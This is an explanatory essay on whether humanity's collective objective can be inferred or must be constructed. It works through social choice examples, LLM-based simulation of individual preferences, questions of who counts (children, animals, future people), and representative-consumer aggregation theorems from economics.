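# Does humanity have a collective objective that can be inferred, or must one be constructed?

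## The question and the terms it needs

A collective objective is a single ranking or scoring of outcomes put forward as what humanity as a whole wants. Rousseau and Condorcet discussed the idea in eighteenth-century France. In the twentieth century, economists turned the subject into a branch of mathematics, social choice theory, which studies how many people's preferences or judgments can yield one decision for all of them. AI researchers have taken an interest more recently, because a system meant to serve people in general needs some account of what they want. The dispute is over whether a well-informed observer could infer that account or somebody has to construct it.

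A world model is a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, including statements about people and about the effects of actions. Suppose that one could predict every person's choices without error. Given five policies, it could produce some eight billion correct rankings, one per person, but none of them would be humanity's. To get a single ranking, somebody must apparently add at least a decision about whose rankings to include and a method for combining them. One could reply that a model able to work out eight billion individual rankings ought to be able to work out humanity's as well. Whether a collective objective can be inferred depends largely on whether that reply is right.

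*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers a similar case, in which an AI understands human values perfectly and could choose which questions science should pursue. The paper argues against letting it choose. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, it holds that deliberation among the people affected settles what counts as significant, so values are not "fixed facts waiting to be discovered", and an AI that chose correctly would still have bypassed that deliberation. The last point need not persuade someone who believes there is a fact about what humanity wants, because it is an objection to who made the decision, and the decision could still be accurate.

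### Fifty-five people and five policies

Eight billion rankings are hard to examine, so this example uses a world of 55 people who each rank five policies, A to E, from best to worst. The numbers come from *We Have a Winner!*, a University of Kentucky classroom exercise in which the letters stand for election candidates.

| Number of people | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
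| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

Each row gives a preference, which here means an ordering of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* requires the ordering to be complete, so that the person can compare any two options (and may be indifferent between them), and transitive, so that someone who puts A above D and D above E also puts A above E. The whole table is the preference profile, which is the full list of everyone's preferences.

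An ordering leaves out how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose that someone offers one of the 18 people in the top row a choice between policy D for certain and a coin toss that brings A on heads and E on tails. The table gives no way to predict her choice. A utility function does, because it assigns numbers to outcomes so that she prefers the option with the higher expected number. If her numbers are 10 for A, 9 for D and 0 for E, the coin toss has an expected value of 5 and she takes D. If D gets a 1 instead, she takes the coin toss. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking in the top row. Doubling all her numbers, or adding seven to each, changes none of her choices, so her 10 and her neighbour's 10 have no common unit. Saying that she gains more from A than he loses requires an interpersonal comparison, which the utility functions alone do not supply.

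An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a preference profile into one collective ranking or choice. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines it as a function, so it must return an answer for every admissible profile. This definition includes dictatorship, the rule under which one person, fixed in advance, always gets their way, so calling a procedure an aggregation rule does not endorse it.

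Many rules use one of two simple counts. One compares two policies head to head by counting the people in each row who rank one above the other, ignoring the other three policies. For example, E beats D by 28 people to 27, because the groups of 12, 10, 4 and 2 rank E higher, while the groups of 18 and 9 rank D higher. An option that beats every other option this way is the head-to-head winner, also called the Condorcet winner, although Ramon Llull had proposed voting by pairs some five centuries before Condorcet. Some profiles have no such winner.

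The other count bears the name of Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda score is the number of points it earns when one counts, over all people, how many other options it stands above. With five policies, a top place earns 4 points and a bottom place none. For E the sum runs:

- 18 people put it third: 18 × 2 = 36
- 12 people put it second: 12 × 3 = 36
- 10 people put it third: 10 × 2 = 20
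- 9 people put it third: 9 × 2 = 18
- 6 people (the groups of 4 and 2) put it first: 6 × 4 = 24

The total is 134 out of a possible 220. This scoring follows the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 5 points down to 1, which raises every policy's total by 55 but does not change their order.

Both results clearly follow from the table, but it is a separate question whether either one, 28 to 27 or 134, has anything to do with what these people want *as a group*.

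### What the phrase can mean

Sometimes "humanity's objective" means what everybody happens to want. Claims that humanity wants to survive, or to be free of some disease, are usually of this sort, and if they are true, it is only because of what individuals prefer. But people quickly stop agreeing once the options force a trade-off. The 55 people don't all rank any two policies the same way. They come closest on D and C, where 43 prefer D and 12 prefer C. In this sense, the group has no objective that would help anyone choose among the five policies.

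The phrase can also mean the aim of humanity as a single agent. A company, for example, may have an aim that none of its employees has as a personal goal. But a group has to be organised in a certain way before it can act as an agent. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) requires that it act flexibly as its goals demand, that its members go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, and that it thereby become able to make and honour commitments. Humanity has no such voice. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states. The philosopher Stephanie Collins uses "humanity" as an example of a large group that is not an agent, and argues that such groups can have abilities but cannot bear obligations. Instrumentalists are more sceptical and hold that talk of what any group believes or wants is only a manner of speaking. The Internet Encyclopedia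 of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* illustrates this view with the sentence that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates ought to remain low. If one can doubt that this is literally true of a central bank, which has a chair and a voting committee, the case for humanity having an aim of its own looks much weaker.

The remaining meaning is a combination of differing individual aims, which is the one that matters for the 55 people and for most proposals to have an AI system serve everyone. It requires an aggregation rule, but it does not require people to agree or humanity to have a mind or a spokesperson. The combined objective may be one that no individual holds, because the collective ranking need not match any row of the table.

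These meanings are easy to confuse. For example, the near-universal dislike of extinction is decent evidence that humanity has an objective in the sense of something everybody wants, but it is no evidence that there is one correct way to combine the aims on which people differ.

### Three answers and the evidence for them

Suppose someone has to fill in the entry for "humanity's objective" in the perfect world model. What kind of thing would that entry be?

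On one answer, the collective objective is a **hidden fact** that exists whether or not anyone computes it, and individual preferences are evidence of it. Statisticians call this a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a researcher infers because it explains what she does observe. Aggregating people's judgments can uncover facts. Dietrich and List recall an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which around 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The ox had a weight before anyone guessed it, and the guesses clustered near that weight because people had looked at the ox.

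Part of AI practice already relies on the same picture. To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a network that scores outputs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) points out that these methods assume a ground-truth reward function that people's preferences reflect, with some noise. It adds that when people differ in what they value, fitting one such function aggregates their preferences in an opaque or flawed way.

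Psychologists studying intelligence and personality have asked for a century what would show that a hidden fact, or latent variable, lies behind people's answers. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, sets out what the usual models assume. The variable must have a true value, or an estimate of it could not be wrong. Once the variable is held fixed, the observed answers should also be statistically independent of one another, because nothing else connected them. The answers in the table of 55 look more like two camps than random errors around one correct ranking. Eighteen people put A first and 37 put it last. If everyone were aiming at the same ranking and missing at random, we would expect some to put A second, third or fourth, but nobody does.

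Even data that fit a model better would not prove that a hidden objective exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to a test, fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly, though no ability lies behind them. A good fit is therefore a reason to consider a hidden fact, but not proof of one. Galton's case was convincing because a scale could measure the weight independently of the guesses. It is hard to say what could provide a similar check for humanity's objective. Perhaps the best one could hope for is that people who start with very different views reach the same ranking as they learn more, and that unrelated methods recover that ranking too.

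**A modelling convenience.** Researchers often combine many measurements into one number without assuming that it refers to anything beyond them. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises a person's status on the index, but nobody thinks that a rise in status caused the pay rise. Researchers treat the index as a single variable because it predicts something, such as health. A collective objective might be justified in the same way if one score predicted treaties, migration or public spending about as well as the full list of preferences does.

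Passing would not show that an AI system should *pursue* what the weights favour, though. The best weights for forecasting may give more weight to rich or well-armed people, since their preferences do more to shape events. Once the purpose is no longer prediction, the data give no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. Borsboom and colleagues similarly object that treating latent variables as mere tools gives no principled ground for preferring any one weighting of the scores. Someone who adopts weights for convenience and then gives them to a machine as a goal has made a choice, perhaps without noticing.

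The collective objective could be **a choice**. On this view, people's preferences are facts, but there is no collective objective until somebody fixes the rule for combining them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this view of AI systems, stating that equal weighting, weighting by population, consensus and looking after the worst-off "encode different normative priorities". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that inference from human data cannot by itself align AI with human values, since someone must still decide whose data to use and whether to leave out, for example, people who are manifestly unethical. He adds that people could be mistaken about what is right. That matters for what an AI system ought to do, but it leaves open whether there is a fact about what humanity wants, rightly or wrongly.

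Two findings would be evidence for the choice answer. The first is that the collective objective changes when one defensible rule replaces another and the profile stays fixed. The second is that people who agree on every entry in the profile still disagree about the rule, and argue about it by appealing to fairness rather than to further observations.

Even a small group has many possible rules. With three people and two options there are eight profiles, and a rule that may declare ties has three possible outputs for each, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561 rules, by the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fifty-five people who each rank five policies can produce 120⁵⁵ profiles, a number with 115 digits, and there are far more rules that pick one policy for each profile. These numbers alone are not evidence that we have a real choice of rule, because most of the rules are silly. If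 a few requirements that everyone accepts eliminated all but one, there would be no real choice to make. Arrow's theorem, which shows that five plausible requirements cannot all hold together, is the best-known obstacle to narrowing the rules down this way. On some profiles, the choice of rule also makes no difference. If all 55 people had put E first, every sensible rule would have picked E.

The answers differ on how the perfect world model should treat the sentence "these 55 people, as a group, prefer E to D". Scientist AI, the safety design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), assigns probabilities only to statements that are either true or false. If the collective objective is a hidden fact, the sentence is already one or the other, and the model can estimate its probability from the evidence. If the collective objective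 is a choice, the sentence is neither until someone specifies a rule for combining the 55 people's preferences. With the words "by head-to-head majority, counting each person once" added, it is true by a margin of one vote.

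## Predicting what each person wants, and deciding who counts

The table for the 55 hypothetical people was already complete. Nobody can interview eight billion real people about every policy, so a world model would have to predict most of the rows in their table. Researchers test how well current AI models do this by collecting information about a person, withholding some of her answers, and having a model guess them.

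### How well models predict particular people

Long interviews make the guesses better. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then used each person's interview and survey answers to respond as that person would. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, it chose the person's actual answer 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and a model given only demographic facts such as age, race and party was right 60.4% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their answers 79.5% of the time.

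Studies often divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a score of 100% then means that the model matches a person's answers as well as she matches them herself two weeks later. The original version of the interview study reported about 85% on this measure. On the current figures, always predicting the most common answer would score 75% without any information about the individual, so it seems fairer to measure improvement from there. Before the division, the most common answer falls about 20 points short of people's own consistency, and the interviews and surveys together close two-thirds of that gap.

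Other studies find much lower accuracy. A digital twin is a language model that is given many of a person's earlier answers and responds to new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 1,784 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave people and twins the same 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. A twin's score was 1 minus its error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts per person averaged 0.746, and random answers averaged 0.629. Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was about 0.20, so an unusually high answer from a twin was only weak evidence that the person had also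 given one.

A model's predictions can be close on average without reflecting how individuals differ. Suppose people rate a carbon tax at 60 out of 100 on average and Maria rates it at 75. A model that predicts 60 for everybody will often be close, but it uses no information about Maria. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore separated the average answer to each question from each person's deviation from it (Maria's is +15). In the data from the twin study, the models' average answers correlated well with the human averages (0.77). But across four public datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the deviations. In all four, predicting the other participants' average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

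Some of each deviation is noise that no model could predict. To measure how much, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, around four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in the deviations persisted. Most of this stable part consisted of people's views on particular questions, and the model recovered only a tenth of those. It recovered roughly a quarter on ten questions about support for policies, the kind of question that matters most for a collective objective.

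The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because one test was harder than the other. The interviews covered many of the subjects that the survey later asked about. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews revealed the answer to one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The twins were tested on entirely new studies. A collective objective has to rank outcomes that people have never faced, so it would need this harder kind of prediction.

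The evidence on predicting unfamiliar choices is not encouraging so far. When the interview participants played economic games for real money, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than guessing the average choice (0.28). HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, interviewed 54 people about subjects such as universal health care and denser housing. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), reported that the best model inferred their current beliefs with 78% accuracy but their answers in new hypothetical situations with only 69%, compared with 86% for the people's own consistency. Longer interviews did not reliably help. On health care, one model was 89% accurate at predicting which way a person would move if she changed her mind, but only 49% accurate at predicting whether she would change it at all.

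Almost all of this work is on Americans. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on value questions from 63 countries, giving them only each person's country and a few other demographic facts. The models reproduced the overall spread of answers reasonably well, but their predictions for individuals were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than looking up the usual answer among real people with the same demographics. The models also exaggerated how much identity determines opinion. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to 67% among simulated ones. This error shifts the predictions for whole groups together, so averaging over more people doesn't remove it.

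Prediction errors are also larger for some people than for others. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) found that simulated respondents in a Dutch panel did worst where answers were subjective or rare. The predicted table may therefore give a person with unusual views a ranking that isn't hers. Her actual preferences would then have no effect on the result, even though nobody decided to exclude her.

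Predicting individuals more accurately does not always make the predicted totals for the group more accurate, either. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that on one immigration question, giving the model more background on each person raised its individual accuracy, but its predicted share of "quite good" answers went from 4 to 13 percentage points too high.

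The models are improving, though. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained the newest one, Chiron, on behavioural records instead of relying on a general chatbot. It predicted individuals' answers with 50% accuracy across 29 domains, against 39% to 42% for leading general models. Models still have plenty of room to improve. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can predict which of two AI answers a particular user would prefer. The best scored 76%, but a model that received the user's actual criteria scored about 98%, so the users' preferences were clear enough to predict, but the reward models could not fully infer them.

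These error rates are currently too high for predictions to settle a close question. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly predicting each of the 55 people's choice between E and D, and its errors are independent. Because the true margin is one vote, the model would identify the correct majority only about 54% of the time. An accurate enough model would remove this practical objection to predicted votes.

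### What a perfect predictor would return

Such a model would fill in the whole preference profile, and we could test each entry by asking that person. We would still lack a collective ranking, because humanity is not another respondent whose answer the model could predict and we could check by asking.

Current models predict averages best, and an average is already a collective answer, but only because the researchers chose an aggregation rule when they prepared the data. They decided whose answers to include, counted each person once, and treated ten points on the scale as the same amount for everybody, which is a large assumption about the intensity of preferences. If they had used the median, the number might have been different, and a good model would have learned to predict the median instead. Similarly, a model can forecast referendums because electoral law already specifies who may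 vote and what counts as winning.

In any case, some rules need more than an average. A head-to-head count depends on how many people rank one policy above another, which can't be worked out from the policies' average ratings. The full profile includes that information, so perfect prediction would be very useful to somebody who had already chosen a rule, because she could work out the result under that rule and every rival.

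### Baum's three decisions

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considers AI systems that would act on the combined ethical views of society. He argues that their designers have to make three decisions, which arise just as much for preferences:

- **Standing**: whose views to include.
- **Measurement**: how to find out what those views are.
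- **Aggregation**: how to combine them into one.

Since different decisions lead to different results, Baum concludes that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover.

Better prediction would not settle how to measure what a person wants. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. An autonomous car that learned from her driving would hurry, while one that asked her how people ought to drive would save energy. A perfect model would predict both her driving and her answer, but somebody would still have to decide which was her preference. The choice of measure can make an enormous difference. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ranged from −6%, where the future matters more than the present, to infinity, where it doesn't matter at all. He attributes much of that range to the researchers'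 procedures.

Even with a single procedure, someone may have to decide which of a person's answers to use. Participants in the interview study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. A model could in principle predict the answer for each day, but a profile can include only one of those answers.

According to Baum, writers on AI ethics have focused on measurement, while social choice theorists have focused on aggregation. Standing has received less attention than either, though it can affect the result just as much.

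### Leaving two people out

E's one-vote win over D depends on the two people in the bottom row of the table. With everyone included, E also beats C by 36 to 19, B by 33 to 22 and A by 37 to 18, so it is the head-to-head winner. If we leave out those two people but keep the same rule and everyone else's preferences, D beats E by 27 to 26, B by 27 to 26, C by 43 to 10 and A by 35 to 18, so D becomes the head-to-head winner.

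Excluding so few people can change the result only when the vote is close. With everyone included, D leads C by 43 to 12, and leaving out any 30 people would not reverse that. Whoever specifies the collective objective can at least compute the winner with and without a disputed group, to see whether the dispute affects the choice.

When it does make a difference who counts, Baum argues that designers cannot simply "let the AI figure it out" by asking people, because some initial group has to do the answering. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. The example of the 55 people shows that letting an initial group decide can go badly, because whichever group is asked may vote to keep its own membership. Suppose that everyone votes on whether to include the pair, choosing whichever answer helps the policy they prefer out of D and E.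 The 53 others would exclude the pair by 27 to 26, while all 55 would include it by 28 to 27.

Those who think the objective is a hidden fact can reasonably reply that we were looking for *humanity's* objective, and that word limits who can be left out. If the two are living human beings, a result that excludes them is wrong about the group it claims to describe. That seems right for adults alive today. It is much less clear whether "humanity" includes infants or people born in 2090, and the word doesn't determine whether an AI system should serve humanity alone. There might be a moral fact about who ought to count. If so, designers could get it wrong, but they couldn't find it by predicting preferences, because they would first have to know whose preferences to consult.

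### Children, paid raters and animals

About a quarter of all people are under 15. Elections exclude them on the ground that they cannot yet make reasoned judgments about whom to vote for. Predicting what people want weakens that argument somewhat, because a five-year-old doesn't have to understand a ballot for her wishes to be predicted. But someone must still decide whether to count what she wants now or what she will want at thirty. Baum thinks that leaving children out may do little harm as long as their parents have standing, since parents generally look after their children's interests. He also points out that the young hold different views on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people, which makes a parent's vote a poor substitute on those questions.

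In current practice, who counts often depends on who is recruited. The people whose comparisons train a reward model are often paid to make them, and everyone else's preferences count only so far as they resemble theirs. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) discusses a similar problem with paid participants in academic studies. A typical study on Prolific, a website for recruiting participants, offers up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is hard to know how that affects who takes part. Dai also mentions polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. These examples suggest that a company could get a different answer about what people want from AI by recruiting differently, though they don't measure how far the people who rate outputs for AI companies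 differ from the public.

A system that learns from its users can also give more weight to the people who use it most. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and Baum describes how a small group that talked to it repeatedly taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

Random sampling would help with these problems. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies collective decisions based on a finite sample of people and issues, and uses machine learning theory to prove how the results carry over to the whole population. Whoever draws the sample must still define that population first. The paper also proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for this setting, so choosing a rule for combining preferences remains difficult even with sampling.

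Animals are not part of humanity, but they would have some influence on a collective objective because many people care about them. Giving them standing of their own would mean also counting what the animals themselves want. Baum imagines robots that manage livestock. If the robots learned their values only from the farm's managers, they might treat the animals even more harshly than human farmhands do. If they learned from the animals as well, they might find ways to reduce the suffering, or even conclude that they should set the animals free. Giving animals standing makes measurement much harder, though. A cow cannot answer a questionnaire, and interpreting her behaviour or brain scans requires assumptions about what it is like to be a cow.

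Counting each individual once also seems odd if nonhumans are included, because bacteria would outvote everyone else. Baum notes that the principle of giving animals less weight because they are less cognitively sophisticated would also give humans less weight than a more sophisticated AI. If AI systems had standing, their owners could make enough copies of them to decide the result.

### People who do not exist yet

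Future people could far outnumber everyone alive today, because the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years. If they have no standing, their interests matter only as much as present people care about them. Nobody can survey them, so Baum suggests that someone alive today might have to act as their proxy and try to describe what they would want. A world model could perhaps forecast their wants instead.

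A forecast is enough for a living person whom nobody has managed to reach, because she already has preferences. Future people are harder to include because the policy being chosen helps to determine who they will be. A large change in housing or transport affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people will be alive than without the change. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting ethical puzzles the non-identity problem. Policy also affects how many people there will be and, through their upbringing, what they will want. An aggregation rule takes one profile as its input, but here each policy leads to a different profile.

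Baum gives the example of posthumans, people whom technology has altered so much that they are no longer quite human. Whether a powerful AI system gives posthumans standing may determine whether they ever exist. If only humans have standing, and most would rather stay as they are, posthumans may never exist. Giving posthumans standing would mean also counting their desire to exist.

Suppose that ten children will be born after the 55 people choose between D and E, and that the choice affects which children are born. Those born under D will grow up to prefer D, and those born under E will prefer E. The eventual population would then prefer D by 37 to 28 under D, and E by 38 to 27 under E. A perfect model would forecast both results, and each policy would have a majority among the people living under it. If the children instead grew up to dislike the policy they were born under, most people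 would prefer the policy that wasn't chosen, whichever it was.

One response is to count only the people who will exist in both cases. E then wins among the original 55, but over several centuries this rule would exclude almost everyone the policy affects. If we instead judge each policy by the people who would live under it, both policies pass. This method would also reward anyone able to shape the population to suit a policy, and Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that manipulators might go as far as fertility policy or genocide. If we count everyone who would exist in either case, E wins 38 to 37, but ten of those votes come from people who will never live. Anyone who believes that the collective objective is a hidden fact has to say which of these populations the fact is about.

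The problem is small for a decision whose effects end within ten years, because nearly everyone affected is already alive. It is most serious for policies on population, climate or human enhancement, where a forecast of what future people will want would also be most useful.

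## Reading an objective off humanity's behaviour as a whole

Researchers may not need to predict eight billion people one at a time. Economists who study how a country responds to higher prices often have only totals, such as how much bread and petrol it bought in a year. They commonly treat these totals as the purchases of a representative consumer, an imaginary buyer who has the whole country's income and spends it to maximise a single utility function. If researchers could fit one utility function to everything humanity does, they would have a collective objective without filling in any of the preference profile.

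This is the strongest case for treating the collective objective as a modelling convenience, because nobody has to believe the imaginary buyer exists. But economists have also used such buyers to judge what people would want. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, discusses a well-known case from the economist Robert Lucas, who chose a representative consumer to match features of total US demand. Lucas calculated that this consumer would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise its consumption growth from 3% to 6% a year.

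In *Beyond the Mean*, Maes and Malhotra (2024) distinguish two kinds of representative consumer. A "positive" one makes choices that match the population's total. A "normative" one also has preferences that are a guide to people's welfare. A collective objective for an AI system to pursue would have to be normative.

### When one buyer can stand for many

Suppose Ana has an income of $100 and Ben has $50. Ana spends $40 on food and Ben spends $20, and each would spend 30 cents of any extra dollar on it. If the government moves $20 from Ana to Ben, she spends $6 less on food and he spends $6 more, so the total stays at $60. A single buyer with $150 could match their combined spending however the money was divided between them. But if Ben would spend 60 cents of each extra dollar on food, the transfer raises the total by $6. A single buyer would have no reason to buy more, because neither prices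 nor total income has changed.

The economist W. M. Gorman stated the general condition in 1953. At given prices, each person's spending on a good must equal a + by, where y is her income. The number a may vary from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone. Total spending on the good is then the sum of the a's plus b times total income, however that income is distributed. Real people differ in what they do with an extra dollar, and Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, think it fair to say that Gorman's representative consumer "almost never exists".

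A weaker version holds everyone's share of total income fixed. If each person also divides her spending among goods in the same proportions however rich she becomes, one buyer does reproduce the total exactly. (Economists call such preferences homothetic.) Sandomirskiy and Ushchev derive this buyer's preferences from the individuals'. Let Eₖ be the cost to person k of reaching a fixed standard of living at given prices, and let βₖ be her share of total income. The buyer's own cost, E, then satisfies

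ln E = β₁ ln E₁ + β₂ ln E₂ + … + βₘ ln Eₘ.

Someone who earns a hundred times as much as her neighbour therefore has a hundred times as much influence on the fitted preferences. This weighting makes sense for predicting sales, but not for deciding what the two of them want.

### When no single objective fits

Without restrictions like these, total demand need not look like the demand of any one person. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved the main results in the 1970s, and Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains what they imply. The results concern excess demand, which is what people want to buy at given prices minus what they already own. Three properties of an ordinary person's excess demand carry over to the total:

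- It changes continuously as prices change.
- It depends only on relative prices.
- The value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.

Debreu showed that nothing else has to carry over. For any function with these three properties, there is a population of ordinary utility-maximisers whose total excess demand is that function, as long as no price gets too close to zero. So a population might choose bundle x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x, which a person with one fixed ranking would not do. In such a case, no single utility function fits the population's choices, even though every individual has a utility function.

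Kirman and a colleague, Koch, had shown that the trouble can arise even when everybody has identical preferences and almost the same income. Kirman concluded that the representative consumer "deserves a decent burial".

The case for abandoning the representative consumer is weaker if the purpose is only to forecast. The theorem concerns what total demand could look like, and in real populations it may be more regular. Jerison notes that data on total demand over time rarely violate the consistency conditions that a single utility function would impose. Kirman himself describes work by Hildenbrand and Grandmont in which a wide enough spread of incomes or tastes makes total demand more regular. Data on individual households are less encouraging. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (*Aggregation without the aggravation?*, 2012) found that they needed "a considerable number" of representative consumers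 to represent the households in their sample.

Kirman objects that even a representative consumer that fits people's total behaviour well before a new policy may not fit it afterwards, because a new policy usually affects some people more than others. He cites a stock-market model in which tighter limits on buying shares with borrowed money change the behaviour of only some investors, so forecasts based on the old representative investor are wrong. The problem would be severe for a powerful AI system acting on a fitted objective, because the system would change people's circumstances far more than a stock-market rule does.

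Kirman also argues that modelling a population as a single consumer can create puzzles. Total consumption in the United States is smoother than a standard theory of saving predicts for one person, and economists had proposed increasingly elaborate accounts of how that person thinks. Clarida instead modelled people of different ages who each follow the standard theory, and their total consumption was about as smooth as in the data. Anyone who finds an odd feature in humanity's fitted objective, such as extreme patience, should therefore check whether any actual person has it.

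### Accurate forecasts and wrong verdicts

Even perfect forecasts may reveal little about welfare, as an example from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev shows. A population spends $1 on rice and $2 on fuel whatever the prices are. The government is considering tariffs that would raise the price of rice from $1 to $32 and cut the price of fuel from $64 to $32, and it wants to know whether they would help.

If everyone has the same tastes and spends a third of their income on rice, the change is as bad for them as losing $1.50 of their combined $3 at the old prices. But the same totals could come from two people, one with $1 who wants only rice and one with $2 who wants only fuel. The change is as bad for the first person as losing 97 cents and as good for the second person as gaining $2, for a combined gain of $1.03. (The paper prints a larger gain, but its own formula gives this one.) The two populations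 buy the same total amounts at every price, so an observer couldn't distinguish them using any amount of data on totals. The representative consumer has the first population's tastes, so using it to evaluate the change gives the wrong answer for the second population if we measure welfare by adding up dollars.

Adding up dollars is arguably a questionable way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. But the representative consumer's utility can be a misleading measure of welfare even when no such comparison is needed. Dow and Werlang (1988), in *The consistency of welfare judgments with a representative consumer*, proved that it can rise when every actual consumer is worse off.

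Jerison gives an example with two goods and two people who always have equal incomes. The price of the first good doubles and the second's stays the same. Each person would need 75% more income to be as well off as before. The utility function fitted to their total purchases predicts those purchases correctly at all prices and incomes, but according to that function, about 12% more income would be enough. So if the price doubles and both incomes rise by 50%, both people are worse off, but the fitted function gives a higher utility than before.

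The error builds up as the price rises to double its original level. To calculate the compensation, an economist can raise the price in tiny steps and, at each step, add enough income to cover the extra cost of what the consumer is then buying. The two people need the same compensation once the price has doubled, but slightly different amounts before that. When the price has risen by half, one needs 38.7% more income and the other 37.5%. In the calculation for the representative consumer, both receive the same income, based on their average purchases, which soon leaves the first person a little short. Jerison assumes that both people cut their purchases of the first good drastically when they fall below their original standard of living (for the first person, a 1% fall cuts them by more than 60%). Because she now buys less, the next step adds less income, which leaves the second person short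 as well. He then cuts his purchases too, and the added income falls further behind what they need.

Few people shop like that. In a later version of the paper, Jerison (2006) shows that such large conflicts require a Giffen good, a good that the representative consumer buys more of when its price rises. He expects the conflicts to be small in most macroeconomic models. For instance, if the representative consumer always spends half its income on each of two goods, the compensation it needs for a doubled price can differ from what the real consumers need by at most about 6%. In his versions of Lucas's growth example, the discrepancy was at most 3.4%, so Lucas's 42% is probably not an error of this kind.

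But never contradicting everyone at once is a very low standard for a collective objective. Most policies help some people and hurt others, so using the fitted function to rank them means favouring some people over others. Dow and Werlang show that whenever the representative consumer never contradicts a unanimous population, its preferences match some social welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes by how well off each person is. There are many such formulas, and Jerison points out that a planner might favour a different one. Paul Samuelson had shown in 1956 that a representative consumer exists if someone continually redistributes income to maximise a given social welfare function. In that case its preferences are the planner's, so an observer who inferred an objective from the data would be recovering the planner's own choice.

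An observer also cannot tell from average purchases alone whether the fitted function is a guide to welfare. Maes and Malhotra show how to test this with slightly more data. If a representative consumer fits the total, its preferences approximate average welfare only if the spread of purchases across people stays the same as incomes rise. The test therefore requires some information about how individuals differ, which the representative consumer was meant to make unnecessary.

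Besides shopping, people fight wars, sign treaties and move across borders, and a single objective fitted to all of this would have to account for coercion. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that language models learn coercive bargains, such as colonial agreements and debt restructurings, along with cooperation, because human records are full of both. To predict a colonial treaty, a fitted objective would have to give the colonial power's wishes much more weight than those of the colonised people, so it would be a poor goal for a machine even if its predictions were right.

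### Whether humanity could have an aim of its own

The discussion so far has treated humanity's behaviour as the sum of what individuals do. If humanity were an agent, as a company arguably is, an observer could instead try to infer humanity's own objective, and the objections to representative consumers would lose much of their force.

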